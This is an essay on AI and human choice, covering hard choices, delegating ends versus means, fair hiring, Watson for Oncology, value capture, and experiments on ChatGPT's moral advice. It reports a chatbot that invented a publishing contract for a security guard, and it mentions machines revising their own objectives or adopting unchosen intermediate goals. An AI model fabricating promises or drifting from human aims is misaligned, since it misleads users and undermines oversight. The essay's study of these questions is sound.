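Perhaps one career really is better for the graduate and she can't tell which. She can be sure that a raise improves law, since the two versions of the job are otherwise identical, but philosophy is so different from law that a small raise wouldn't settle how they compare. Her judgements that neither career is better would then show only that she can't tell which one is. The claim that a machine knows better than she does depends on this reading, because there has to be a fact about which career is better for the machine to find.

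Chang replies that some hard choices concern matters on which the chooser is the authority. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. No one else could tell her that she is wrong about how they taste to her now. A patient might similarly find that a week of severe pain is neither more nor less painful to her than a year of moderate headaches, nor equally painful. Chang extends the point to choices where people lack this authority by arguing that they don't need certainty, only enough confidence to act on. Someone on her way to work, for example, can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights.

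The extension is less convincing for careers, since how a career turns out depends on many things a graduate doesn't know. But more facts might not help. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the choice would still have been hard even if the student could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be. Wang adds that most philosophers working on the subject agree, although a minority hold that such choices are hard only because of ignorance. Real choices are probably hard partly because of ignorance and partly for reasons that more facts wouldn't remove. A program that showed the graduate what junior lawyers do might reveal that she would hate the work, and then the choice would no longer be hard.

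The careers might instead be *incomparable*, so that no ranking of any kind holds between them. This is a stronger claim than saying they lack a common unit of value, since things without one can still be ranked. A lifetime's achievement is clearly better than a slice of apple pie, though nobody can say how many slices it is worth. If law and philosophy are incomparable, a machine that ranks them or declares a tie is mistaken. Chang objects that people choose careers as rational agents, whereas a choice between incomparable options would fall outside reason. The philosopher Joseph Raz, as she reports him, disagrees because he thinks that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose it over an incomparable banana, even though the want is no reason to rank the pear higher. Chang answers that this either counts the want twice or changes what the choice was about. If Raz is right, prediction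 is more useful than Chang allows, since a program might detect a want that the graduate already has but hasn't noticed.

Others, including John Broome, think that hard choices are cases of vagueness. It may be indeterminate whether law is better than philosophy, much as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, treat the uncertainty about values in AI safety as a problem of vagueness and trace it through the design, training and deployment of a system. If hard choices are cases of vagueness, a machine may draw the line anywhere within the vague region without being wrong, but it won't know anything that the graduate doesn't.

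In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang uses a coin-flip test to argue that hard choices aren't hard because of uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy. If they were, she says, nothing about how the options relate would count against flipping a coin, but in a hard choice something always does. Wang, however, would happily toss a coin between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, and counts this as a hard choice too. People may also refuse to toss a coin over careers simply because so much is at stake. The coin test therefore can't rule out all three explanations on its own.

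The dispute about AI doesn't require settling which of these theories is right. If the careers are on a par, incomparable, or vague in their ranking, there was no better career for a machine to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from Isaiah Berlin's view that some values conflict with no correct exchange rate between them. For these conflicts, it argues, "there is no right weighting to know". A machine could find the better career only if there is one and the person simply doesn't know which it is. Even then, finding it wouldn't answer the argument from self-determination, which is meant to hold even when the machine chooses well.

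### Two mistakes in the design of AI

Chang thinks that prohibiting machines from making decisions for us would be unfortunate and probably unenforceable, since banks already use algorithms to decide who gets a mortgage. She would rather change how designers build these systems. In the February 2025 Oxford talk that Cheng describes, Chang argued that current AI rests on two mistakes about human values.

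One mistake is to assume that a machine can achieve something of value by pursuing a stand-in that isn't itself a value. For instance, a company wants the best candidate, but its program looks for CVs that resemble those of current staff and so marks down good applicants who are demographically unlike them. A program that ranks treatments by expected survival seems open to the same complaint. Chang doesn't deny that a stand-in can work in a narrow range of cases, but she thinks none works across a wide range. She wants systems that process facts about value directly, and she wants small systems for different kinds of value problem instead of one large system. It isn't obvious how a machine could process facts about value directly, because it has to learn about value from records of what people have said or done, and those records could be unreliable stand-ins too.

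The other mistake is to assume that of any two options, one must be better or they must be equal. In an earlier article in the New Statesman (2021), Chang complained that AI treats values like inches or grams, as if the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn belonged on one scale. Designers usually give each consideration a weight, look at the results, and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. On her view, this can go wrong even if the designers are careful and fair-minded, because no set of weights is correct in a hard choice.

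Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and pass them to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* gives the example of two job candidates with different qualifications who aren't equally good, though neither is better. A conventional program would rank them or call a tie, while a program on Chang's model could report that they are on a par. This changes the main purpose of having a human in the loop from catching the machine's errors, of which there may be none, to making a commitment that the choice needs and only people can make.

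This would divide the work differently from Moor's rule. A system could reject a clearly worse candidate, even if that involved value judgements, and people would decide among the rest. The boundary is hard to find because Chang's conditions for parity, that the options are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood, are imprecise. She admits that they need more detail before anyone could apply them to every case. A hospital that defined the neighbourhoods narrowly would leave almost no choices to its patients, but could still claim to hand over every hard one.

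### Whether a system can tell that a choice is hard

Wang agrees with Chang that current AI does not allow for hard choices but thinks Chang's explanation is too far removed from the technology. Wang calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equal, a broader category than Chang's parity. Wang then asks whether systems that pursue several objectives could identify such options.

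Many of these systems combine the objectives into a single score, which rules out incommensurability because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Others use *Pareto optimisation*, which discards an option if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. Law and philosophy would both remain, but so would the options in many easy choices. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each is better in some respect, but nobody would find the choice hard. Equally good options can also remain together, so the result doesn't show which choices among the remaining options are easy, which are ties and which are hard. *The Specification Trap* adds that a system that has to act must still select one of them, by using a hidden weighting, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a person each time.

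Data about what people choose doesn't show whether they had a preference beforehand. Someone who books a flight to Lisbon rather than another city may have preferred Lisbon from the start, found the cities incommensurable and picked one, or formed a preference by deliberating. The booking is the same in all three cases. This is a further problem for systems that infer ends from behaviour, since a person may have made many of her past choices without a preference to reveal.

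Chatbots can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang regards this as playing the part of a decision-maker, because a chatbot doesn't weigh the user's objectives as its own. A user who only wants advice may not care, as long as the chatbot correctly identifies which choices are hard. But Wang also doubts that developers could train it to do so reliably. Most data don't distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and ordinary survey respondents would struggle to draw the distinction.

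Wang suggests a possible solution in which a system uses several scoring formulas with slightly different weights and requires them all to favor the same option. Suppose one formula gives security a weight of 0.45 and another gives it 0.55. With the marks used above, the first scores law at 5.8 and philosophy at 6.2, and the second reverses the scores, so the system reports a hard choice. After the raise, law scores 5.89 on the first formula and 6.31 on the second. Philosophy still scores higher on the first and law on the second, so the choice remains hard, as the small-improvement argument requires. If the law firm also offered much more interesting cases, raising law's mark for excitement from 4 to 6, law would score higher on both formulas and the choice would be easy.

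The proposal is only conceptual, and it moves the decision about ends to whoever chooses the range of weights. If the range ran from 0.45 to 0.49, every formula would rank philosophy first, and the graduate would never learn that the choice was hard. Still, a designer defending a range claims less than one defending a single number, and a user could ask to see the results for weights just outside the range.

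If a system does identify a hard choice, Chang would have it stop and wait for a person, which Wang thinks is often impractical. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk, and handing each one to the passenger would be dangerous and pointless. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and military uses. Wang also considers it a double standard to demand that AI recognise hard choices when people have relied for decades on older software that can't, though the problem grows as systems become more general and work with less supervision.

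People can sometimes decide before the software runs. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of rules for allocating donated livers. Sharing organs over longer distances helps the sickest patients wherever they live but increases transport times and risks to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, identified those that no other rule beat on every count, and left the final choice to policymakers. Once they have chosen, software can rank patients in seconds. This partly answers Wang's objection about speed, because people made the commitment even though no one is present when the software applies it. With driving software, however, engineers adjust the weights during testing, and Wang says nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement. The engineers haven't committed to anything on the passengers' behalf, or even seen themselves as choosing.

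When no one can decide beforehand, the system might pick at random. Wang accepts this for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. Or the system might *resolve* the choice by revising its own objectives until it had a preference. Wang says no known technology lets a machine do this as people do, and isn't sure anyone should build one. A machine that could change its objectives might be harder to interpret and more likely to drift away from human aims. It would also be settling ends itself, which the objection rules out.

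### Ends that are still taking shape

The graduate knows that she cares about security and excitement, but some people have to choose before they know what they will care about. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) brings together three philosophers who have written about such choices.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit called some big decisions *opting*. As Ji explains the term, a person who opts makes a choice that will change her and that she can't easily reverse, knowing that she is giving up another life. This is difficult partly because of what L. A. Paul calls *transformative experiences*, which teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and sometimes also change what they value. Becoming a parent, for example, may change the preferences on which someone based her decision to have a child. Agnes Callard describes *aspiration*, in which a person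 works towards a value she only partly understands. A beginner who wants to love classical music doesn't yet hear what its admirers hear, and she learns to by listening, practising and being disappointed.

Ji argues that AI can weaken people's capacity to make such a choice while still letting them appear to make it. Suppose a career program tells a school leaver that nursing is her best match. She applies, and later calls nursing her choice. But the program may have made one future look realistic and let others drop out of view before she had any idea what they would be like. Having many options wouldn't prevent this. In Ji's account, the school leaver may either adopt a future that the system has shaped before she has had room to question it, or *drift*, becoming committed through a series of small steps without noticing. Chang uses "drifting" differently, for cases in which people know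 that they are choosing.

Ji's two examples give the argument uneven support. In the first, a security guard in Guangdong wrote poetry between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months a chatbot praised his poems, promised him a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and named a place where he could meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. The story is terrible, but the problem was mostly that the chatbot invented facts, and the guard seems to have known very well what he wanted. Ji's other example fits the argument better. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, and AI then takes over some of the entry-level work she was training for. But newspapers and parents gave students similar advice, and Ji offers no measurements showing that AI has weakened anyone's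 capacity to choose.

Ji's recommendations are still worth considering. Systems should disclose what they can't predict and what values their advice assumes. Designers should account for users who have few people to ask and may have only the recommendation to go on, while well-supported users can treat it as one opinion among many. When advice turns out badly, institutions should have records of the assumptions behind it and give people a second chance at the options it closed off. This would make some choices more reversible than they are now, and so less like opting.

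One reply is that human choosers are in the same position. The woman thinking about having a child can't predict her future self any better than a program can, and may do worse, since she has hunches and a few friends' stories while the program may have records of how thousands of similar people felt five years later. If Paul's point counts against relying on the program, it seems to count equally against relying on her.

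The reply is correct about knowledge, since transformative experience gives no reason to think that people choose their futures more accurately than a machine would. But more accurate predictions may not settle her choice. Suppose the records show that most people like her are glad of their choice, whether or not they had children. Each group is judging by values that its own choice helped to form, and more records wouldn't show which group's values she should use. The reply also doesn't affect Callard's point, because learning to value something isn't the same as predicting that one will. A program can find the beginner a teacher and suggest where to start, but she has to do the listening herself.

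The reply does mean that Ji's demand for honesty should apply to people too. Parents, teachers and careers advisers often speak as if they knew how a life would turn out. A program that reports that it can't predict whether a woman would be glad to be a parent is more honest than an aunt who is sure she knows. Ji worries specifically that a score or a probability makes an open question look settled. Experiments could test whether people give such figures more weight than they give an aunt's certainty.

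## Whether means can be delegated without delegating ends

Someone who has decided for herself to become a parent or a lawyer may still use software to find a flat, a doctor and the way to both. The objection to systems that settle ends allows this, as long as finding the means doesn't also settle part of the end. Even a navigation program may not meet that condition. When a driver enters an address, the program usually looks for the quickest route, but she might have preferred the coast road, a route without tolls, or one that doesn't take traffic past a school. By minimising travel time, the program applies a standard for a good journey that the driver didn't give it.

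### Johnson's reply to Moor

Moor's rule that computers should never decide our basic goals, or the priorities among them, assumes that computers can make other decisions without also deciding these goals and priorities. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, suggests that they cannot, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making. If she is right, hospitals and companies may break the rule whenever they let a computer decide anything important.

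Moor's defenders could reply that a developer, not the navigation program, chose quickness. But as with the weight in the treatment formula, the objection depends on the driver not having chosen it.

A better reply is that people can follow a rule more or less closely. No judge is entirely free of prejudice, but it is still worth telling judges to put their prejudices aside, because some manage it better than others. Moor's rule could work the same way if some systems settle much less of people's ends than others do. Whether they do depends on how closely ends are tied to means and how ends get into a system.

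### Learning what one wants by looking for it

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people can't sensibly judge an end apart from the means it requires. He called the aims that guide action *ends-in-view* and treated them rather like hypotheses. A person adopts one, learns what it would involve, and may then change it. Dewey used a comic story from Charles Lamb to show that people who consider only the end can miss what is wrong with the means. In the story, people first taste roast pork after a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more.

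More ordinary cases work the same way. A couple want to live by the sea. They look at prices, train times and damp, and after a few weekends they realise that they really wanted somewhere to walk before breakfast, which they could have next to a park for half the money. If they had told a program to find them a house by the sea, it might have found an excellent one, and they might not have discovered that they wanted something else.

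Dewey's point leaves the distinction between ends and means intact, since at any given moment the couple could have said what they wanted and what they were doing to get it. But it shows that someone who hands over the search for means may also lose occasions to reconsider the end. A program that returns only the best match preserves hardly any of these occasions. It could preserve some by also reporting how much time and money the house would take, and by including a few houses that don't quite meet the instructions.

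### What makes a hiring process fair

Henry Richardson's account of deliberation raises a different difficulty. Many ends are too vague to act on, so people have to *specify* them by filling in details such as what, when, how and for whom. A good specification, roughly, narrows the original end without abandoning it and fits with the person's other commitments. The same end usually has several possible specifications, and choosing one is a decision about what the end is, even though it looks like the first step in carrying it out.

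Suppose a company tells a software supplier that it wants a fair hiring process. It has 20 jobs and 100 applicants. Sixty of the applicants have done internships, mostly unpaid, and the other 40 couldn't afford to. The supplier could make "fair" specific in at least three ways:

- Everyone takes the same test and the 20 highest scorers get the jobs. Former interns do better on the test, so 17 of them are among the 20, along with three of the others.
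- Both groups have the same success rate. One in five from each group gets a job, which makes 12 former interns and eight others.
- Applicants who would do the job well have the same chance whether or not they were interns. If this describes 30 of the former interns and ten of the others, half of each get jobs, which makes 15 and five.

These are closer to what Wiggins calls constituents of fairness than to means to it in the way that a drug is a means to relieving pain, since each is an answer to the question of what fairness in hiring consists of. A supplier who picks one of them decides part of what the company aims at, even though the company set the goal and the supplier would probably describe the choice as technical. The managers might have rejected the test-based version if they had thought about it, for example because they had promised to recruit from local families who can't afford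 unpaid work. But they can only check whether a version fits such commitments if they know that somebody made a choice.

Some of the supplier's decisions are only about means, such as which company hosts the test and whether the results arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday. These make no difference to anyone's idea of fairness. The time limit is less clear, because a short one favours people who work fast and the job may not require speed. So ends and means can be distinguished here, but not by separating what the company asked for from what the supplier did.

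### How a goal changes during development

Basing fairness on how well people do the job has a further problem, because nobody knows how well people will do before hiring them. A program has to predict their performance, so somebody has to define good performance in terms of something measurable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. "Personable" is hard to measure, so the employer may settle for sales figures, which are easy to monitor. The program then looks for applicants with the highest predicted sales, which is no longer quite what the employer wanted.

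Data scientists call this work *problem formulation*. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into three main decisions: what to predict, what information to use, and which cases the predictions should cover. A bank that wants creditworthy customers might predict the chance that each applicant will miss a payment. By this measure, someone who always pays on time is an ideal customer, even if she skips meals to do it. A bank that cared whether its customers could comfortably afford their loans would have to predict something else.

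A poor proxy can be very hard to detect. Passi and Barocas point out that police forces and courts often use arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrests are a racially biased record of it. A model trained on arrests learns the bias. Its developers will probably test it on other arrest records, which contain the same bias, so the model may look accurate.

Passi and Barocas also studied how people make these decisions at work. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American company, where a subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold them to dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The goal then changed as follows:

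1. Colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the borrower's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the borrower wanted. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined a good lead as someone the dealer was likely to finance.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each borrower with the dealer most likely to approve the loan. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said that they couldn't do the matching without this information.
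3. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect approval. CarCorp had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest.
4. Market research, and some word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The task became predicting whether a borrower's score was above or below 500.

Many of the records fell between 476 and 525, so nobody could tell which side of the line they belonged on. The models did little better than chance on those records, and the company eventually halted the project.

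The team would have described both versions of the task as improving the quality of leads, but the two would have treated borrowers very differently. Matching gave nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, whereas under the threshold CarCorp would have dropped people with scores below 500, even if dealers had financed people like them before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have reproduced whatever prejudices the dealers had, while the threshold might have introduced dealers to borrowers they usually ignored. They report that nobody on the team explicitly debated the ethics of either version. The cost and availability of data had much more influence on the choice between them.

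This resembles Dewey's account, since the team changed its aim after finding out what it could achieve. But Dewey had in mind people who reconsider whether an end is worth having. At CarCorp, nobody judged that a credit score above 500 was a better definition of quality than a dealer's approval; the team used it because they had some data for it. The case also gives some support to Johnson's view that values and computer decisions are intertwined, although here people intertwined them before a working system existed.

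The available methods may even lead people to adopt an end. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that use data to predict how large a discount will attract each applicant. A university can divide a $20,000 scholarship, which might have covered all the fees of one poor student, into four smaller ones for richer students who will pay the rest. One journalist estimated that this would bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. Some critics blame the university for choosing a bad goal, while others blame data mining for encouraging universities to think this way. Passi and Barocas think both explanations leave out the work in between, where staff decide what counts as a good student and how to weigh diversity against revenue.

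Choices about ends can also enter at other stages. Dobbe and colleagues identify four: deciding what a system is for and whom it serves, choosing which features of the world it represents, deciding what it optimises, and fitting it into the institution that will use and oversee it. The choice of features is easy to overlook. If a hospital's data contain nothing about comfort, a patient can't make comfort count by adjusting the program's weights. Thresholds and displays matter too, since a list of the top three treatments leaves out a fourth that the patient might have wanted. A capable agent may also adopt intermediate goals that nobody chose while pursuing its assigned goal.

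### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments, and philosophers disagreed about whether it had taken over a choice of ends. Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system. It took details from a patient's record, prompted her doctor to check them, and searched the medical literature. It then listed treatments, marking recommended ones green, those worth considering amber and inadvisable ones red.

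In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) objects to an AI system that ranked treatments by a single value, longer life, which the patient hadn't chosen and might not share. A person with a terminal illness may prefer comfort to more chemotherapy. Doctors could see information about side effects and discuss the list with the patient, but McDougall thinks patients' values should drive the ranking rather than come in afterwards as a reaction to it. She also worries that a ranked list makes the choice look like a calculation with a right answer. She wants hospitals to keep such systems but make them *value-flexible*, so that they rank treatments by each patient's own goals. This might also prompt doctors to ask about those goals more often.

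The list presented outcomes as disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. A treatment can delay a recurrence without postponing death, so even a patient who wanted to live as long as possible might have had reason to question the ranking.

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, makes three objections to McDougall. One is that Watson used machine learning and wasn't really AI, but this does little to answer a complaint about whose values it applied. Another is that machine learning is well suited to personalising medicine, so future versions could take account of patients' values better than overworked oncologists do. McDougall could welcome this, since it is more or less what she recommends.

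Di Nucci's most important objection is that hospitals delegate only advice to Watson, so the doctor and patient still make the decision and keep their autonomy. In The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology*, IBM similarly said it wished to preserve "the autonomy of physician decision-making". That phrase refers to the doctor's autonomy, although IBM also spoke of doctors making decisions with their patients. Di Nucci adds that doctors already present ranked options and shouldn't pressure patients either. He is right, but a doctor's ranking may be open to the same objection as Watson's if she hasn't asked what the patient wants.

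Di Nucci ends by suggesting that including the patient's point of view in the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that machine learning is good at including it. He also assumes that a ranking can be purely medical. A table showing typical survival and side effects for each treatment could come close, but ranking the treatments requires deciding how much each outcome counts. If Di Nucci wants medical advice without the patient's values, he should prefer the table to the ranking.

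McDougall denied that she was predicting a technological apocalypse, and her reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), repeats that such systems bring both risks and opportunities. Researchers could test part of the disagreement. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest borrowing a measure called *value-congruence* from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that explain treatment options. It assesses how well a patient's choice matches what she says matters to her. If patients who saw a survival ranking chose in line with their values as often as patients who saw an unranked table, McDougall's worry would be weaker. But their values might have changed after they saw the ranking, and the measure could miss that.

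### Choosing which evidence to trust

Some of the values built into Watson concerned evidence rather than patients' goals. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) describes a 2017 trial of Watson at Denmark's leading hospital. For 31 invented patients, about a third of its recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were fairly similar, and a third were completely different. The doctors and IBM attributed the differences mainly to Watson's reliance on American guidelines and studies. The Danish doctors considered many of those studies biased and placed more trust in Nordic research based on registries of the whole population.

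Watson linked to the studies it relied on but didn't show how it weighted them. Tupasela and Di Nucci describe this as hiding value judgements, and they seem right, since deciding which research to trust involves judgement. But the Danish and American doctors may have wanted the same thing for their patients. A program that relies on the wrong studies may lead to worse treatment for a patient, but it doesn't set her goals in life.

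Johnson's claim is therefore less damaging to the objection than it first seems. Even if all computer decisions involve values, only some of those values are ends that belong to the person affected. The other values can still affect how much those ends count. If the most rigorous trials measure survival, because survival is easy to record, a program that favours rigorous trials will have more evidence to use about survival than about comfort. A preference for good evidence might then reduce the influence of comfort on the ranking without anyone having decided that it should.

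### When people adopt the measure as their aim

When a system pursues a simplified version of what people want, they may start to want the simplified version themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. An institution or a piece of technology gives a person a simple version of her rich and subtle values, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up pacing around the kitchen late at night to reach 10,000 steps.

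Nguyen draws on research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into rankings of American law schools. Without a ranking, applicants had to ask what they wanted from a legal education, since schools had different missions and strengths. Once a magazine ranked the schools, many applicants aimed for the highest one that would take them. On Nguyen's view, they have outsourced part of the work of forming their values, and the values they get don't fit them very well, because whoever designed the ranking had to make it suit everybody.

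This is close to the value collapse that Edelman and colleagues fear from AI assistants, but it can happen even when the system doesn't act for anyone. A recruiter whose software shows predicted sales for each applicant may at first treat the figure as a rough guide. After a year she may think of a good colleague as someone who sells a lot. The software only helped her find people, which looks like a task about means, but it also changed what she looks for.

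Measures can also improve people's aims. A manager who sees figures on how often her company rejects applicants who couldn't afford internships may start to care about something she had never noticed. Some people also adopt a simple target deliberately. A runner might train for a four-hour marathon, then drop the target after the race. Value capture is worrying mainly when the person hasn't thought about the measure and couldn't easily give it up. It is hard to say how common this is, since many people who use step counters and rankings take them lightly.

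### Wishes without the ability to act

The objection is mainly about protecting people's ends, with little on how many of the means they can safely hand over. In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, Green thinks that people could keep all their ends and still lose their freedom. He imagines a world in which AI does everything people used to do, and much that they never could. They would still want to travel, write and learn, but they couldn't do any of it without a machine. He calls them "enslaved masters", after an interpretation of Hegel in which a master who can't do anything for himself is effectively a slave to the person who does the work.

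Green's people control their ends but hardly any means, the reverse of Bari, the woman in the isolated community. Bari wasn't running her own life, and Green's people probably wouldn't be either. The argument from self-determination can accommodate this, as it could Lenman's story, but leaving a person in charge of what she wants is not enough if she can't act on it.

One reply is that nearly everyone is already dependent in this way. Most people can't set a bone, generate electricity or grow enough food to get through a winter, and they don't usually feel like slaves to the people who do these things for them. Green accepts dependence on fire and electricity but considers dependence on intelligence entirely different, mainly because when one person delegates a job to another, a human being still knows how to do it and can explain it. That is not always reassuring to an individual, who may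 understand her surgeon no better than she would understand a machine. It matters more for a society, which could train more surgeons but might be unable to replace a system that nobody understood.

Dependence also gives power to whoever controls the means. If one company's agent were the only way to book a doctor, find a job or write to a landlord, the company could influence which goals people pursued by making some of these things easier than others. People can reduce this danger by having several suppliers and by keeping some ability to manage without them.

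Dewey's view suggests a further reason to worry, which Green doesn't discuss. People often learn what they want by trying to get it. A recruiter who reads applications herself may notice that the people she most wants to meet have unusual careers and modest sales. A recruiter who sees only a shortlist can still judge whether she likes the people on it, but she doesn't find out what she would have noticed in the other applications. If people delegated all their means, they would have fewer occasions to improve their ends, even if no system tried to influence them. Green does expect systems to try, through surveillance, recommendations and nudges.

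Green's conclusion is too strong. He says that people who voluntarily choose such a future may not understand what they are doing, and that we owe it to them to stop them, as we would stop someone from selling himself into slavery. This would be reasonable only if the dependence were nearly total and very hard to reverse. A man who lets an agent do his taxes, shopping and travel arrangements gets worse at all three, but he can take any of them back with a few weekends of effort.

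### A line of degree

If nearly every system settles some small part of somebody's ends, the objection can't rely on a sharp line between delegating means and delegating ends. It could instead treat the difference as a matter of degree. The more easily a person can see a system's value choices, challenge them and have them changed, the less the system would settle her ends for her.

McDougall's complaint that Watson's values were fixed and covert fits this proposal well. Dobbe and colleagues explain in more detail how such values could be challenged. They want developers to create ways for the people affected by a system to object to its design, and to treat their dissent as information about what the design has missed. Developers would settle in advance only the questions that would otherwise stop the system from working, and leave the rest to the people affected. If those people can't agree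 on what the system should represent, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep open the option of not building it.

The proposal gives sensible results in easy cases. A driver can see that the program is looking for the quickest route, and she can tell it to avoid tolls or turn off towards the coast and let it recalculate. A borrower whom CarCorp had dropped for a score below 500 would probably never have known about the threshold, let alone been able to dispute it.

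It works less well for a hospital that is open about its priorities. Suppose the hospital prints its weight of 0.7 on length of life on the consent form, explains it clearly, accepts complaints and reviews the figure every January. A patient whose weight is 0.5 still gets treatment A in March. She can see the hospital's choice and contest it, and the hospital may even revise it, but too late for her. The conditions therefore have to hold for the person whose end is at stake, and before the decision takes effect.

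It also matters who can revise a system's priorities. Tupasela and Di Nucci note that IBM regularly updated Watson, and that published studies had tested versions 17.1 and 18.9, but that IBM's website gave no version history. If a treatment moved from amber to green between versions, a doctor might have been unable to tell whether there was new evidence or IBM had changed the scoring. If a supplier can change a system's priorities without telling anyone, making them revisable leaves the patient with less control.

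Showing people the choices that change the result would be more useful than showing them every choice, because a large system involves thousands and few people would read the list. In the hiring example, suppose the company takes the highest scorers within each group. Twelve of the former interns and three of the others then get jobs under all three definitions of fairness. Only the last five places depend on which definition the company adopts. If the software reported this, the managers could spend an afternoon on those five places, knowing that they were deciding what they meant by "fair".

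Even then, the designers decide which alternatives to compare. If they left out the definition based on equal success rates, the software would report that only two places were in doubt. An outsider who could add her own definitions would be a useful check.

Value capture is harder to deal with. The recruiter who now thinks of a good colleague as someone who sells a lot may know exactly what the software predicts. She could object to it and have it changed within a week, but she no longer wants to. All three conditions are met, yet the software has changed her ends, so the proposal has the same weakness as Kuflik's test. Colleagues who don't use the software might notice the change before she does.

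Because of these difficulties, a system's official purpose is not enough to show which side of the line between means and ends it falls on. The difficulties also undermine the objection's original ranking of systems, because a system that only looks for means may settle more of a person's ends than one that openly recommends an end. A patient can disagree with a program that tells her she should care more about comfort and explains why, but a program that sorts her treatments by survival without telling her gives her nothing to disagree with.

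## Whether people who take advice from AI still choose for themselves

Being able to disagree with a program protects a patient's choice only if she would disagree when she had good reason to. Defenders of decision support assume she would. Researchers have started to test this assumption with experiments on moral advice and writing aids, an analysis of real conversations, and surveys of what people want to hand over to AI.

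Evidence that advice changes minds doesn't prove the defenders wrong. If a friend talks the patient out of treatment A, she has still decided for herself, as long as she thought about what the friend said. The problem arises when the advice changes her mind with very little thought of her own. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) draw roughly this distinction in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. They use the term *AI delegation* for building an AI system's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or less deliberation than usual. Taking treatment A because a chatbot recommended it may be delegation in this sense, but asking the chatbot about side effects is not. They add that existing studies mostly look at what people intend or report, and seldom at whether they rely on AI in decisions that matter.

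### Moral advice with and without reasons

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer varied with the wording of the question. In an experiment they published in 2023, people who read one of these answers tended to agree with it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

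Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the chatbot's arguments explained its influence. They gave American participants a dilemma in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant first read some advice, which recommended either pushing the stranger or leaving him alone. It came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The 1,269 participants who could correctly identify their adviser and its advice then said whether pushing would be right. These are the percentages who said yes:

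| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78 | 19 | 59 |

The last column is a rough measure of influence. If nobody goes against advice just to be contrary, then in the first row 27% would approve of pushing regardless of ChatGPT's advice, 30% would disapprove regardless, and the other 43% would follow the advice. Neither adding an argument nor replacing ChatGPT with the moral advisor made a statistically detectable difference, but with about 160 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

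Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are unpleasant, so people take any advice as an easy way out and find reasons for it afterwards. Participants who followed the advice also found it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, although the advice was the same. This fits the suggestion, but participants who read a bare recommendation may instead have supplied the argument themselves and found it convincing. The argument for pushing the stranger is that five lives are more than one, and almost anyone could think of that unaided.

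The result still casts doubt on the hope that systems will leave people free if they explain their verdicts. Reasons give the patient something to disagree with, but she may accept the verdict just as readily as she would without them. The experiment is less relevant to Socratic assistants, which don't give verdicts.

Krügel and colleagues chose this dilemma because advice had strongly influenced people's answers to it before, so the effect might be smaller for other dilemmas. The study took about five minutes, nothing depended on the answers, and no group judged the case without advice. The advice dates from December 2022, and by the time of writing ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and declined to take a side. Someone deciding about her own cancer treatment has much more reason than the participants did to resist a stranger's opinion, though she may also be more desperate for one.

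### Changing a belief and changing a value

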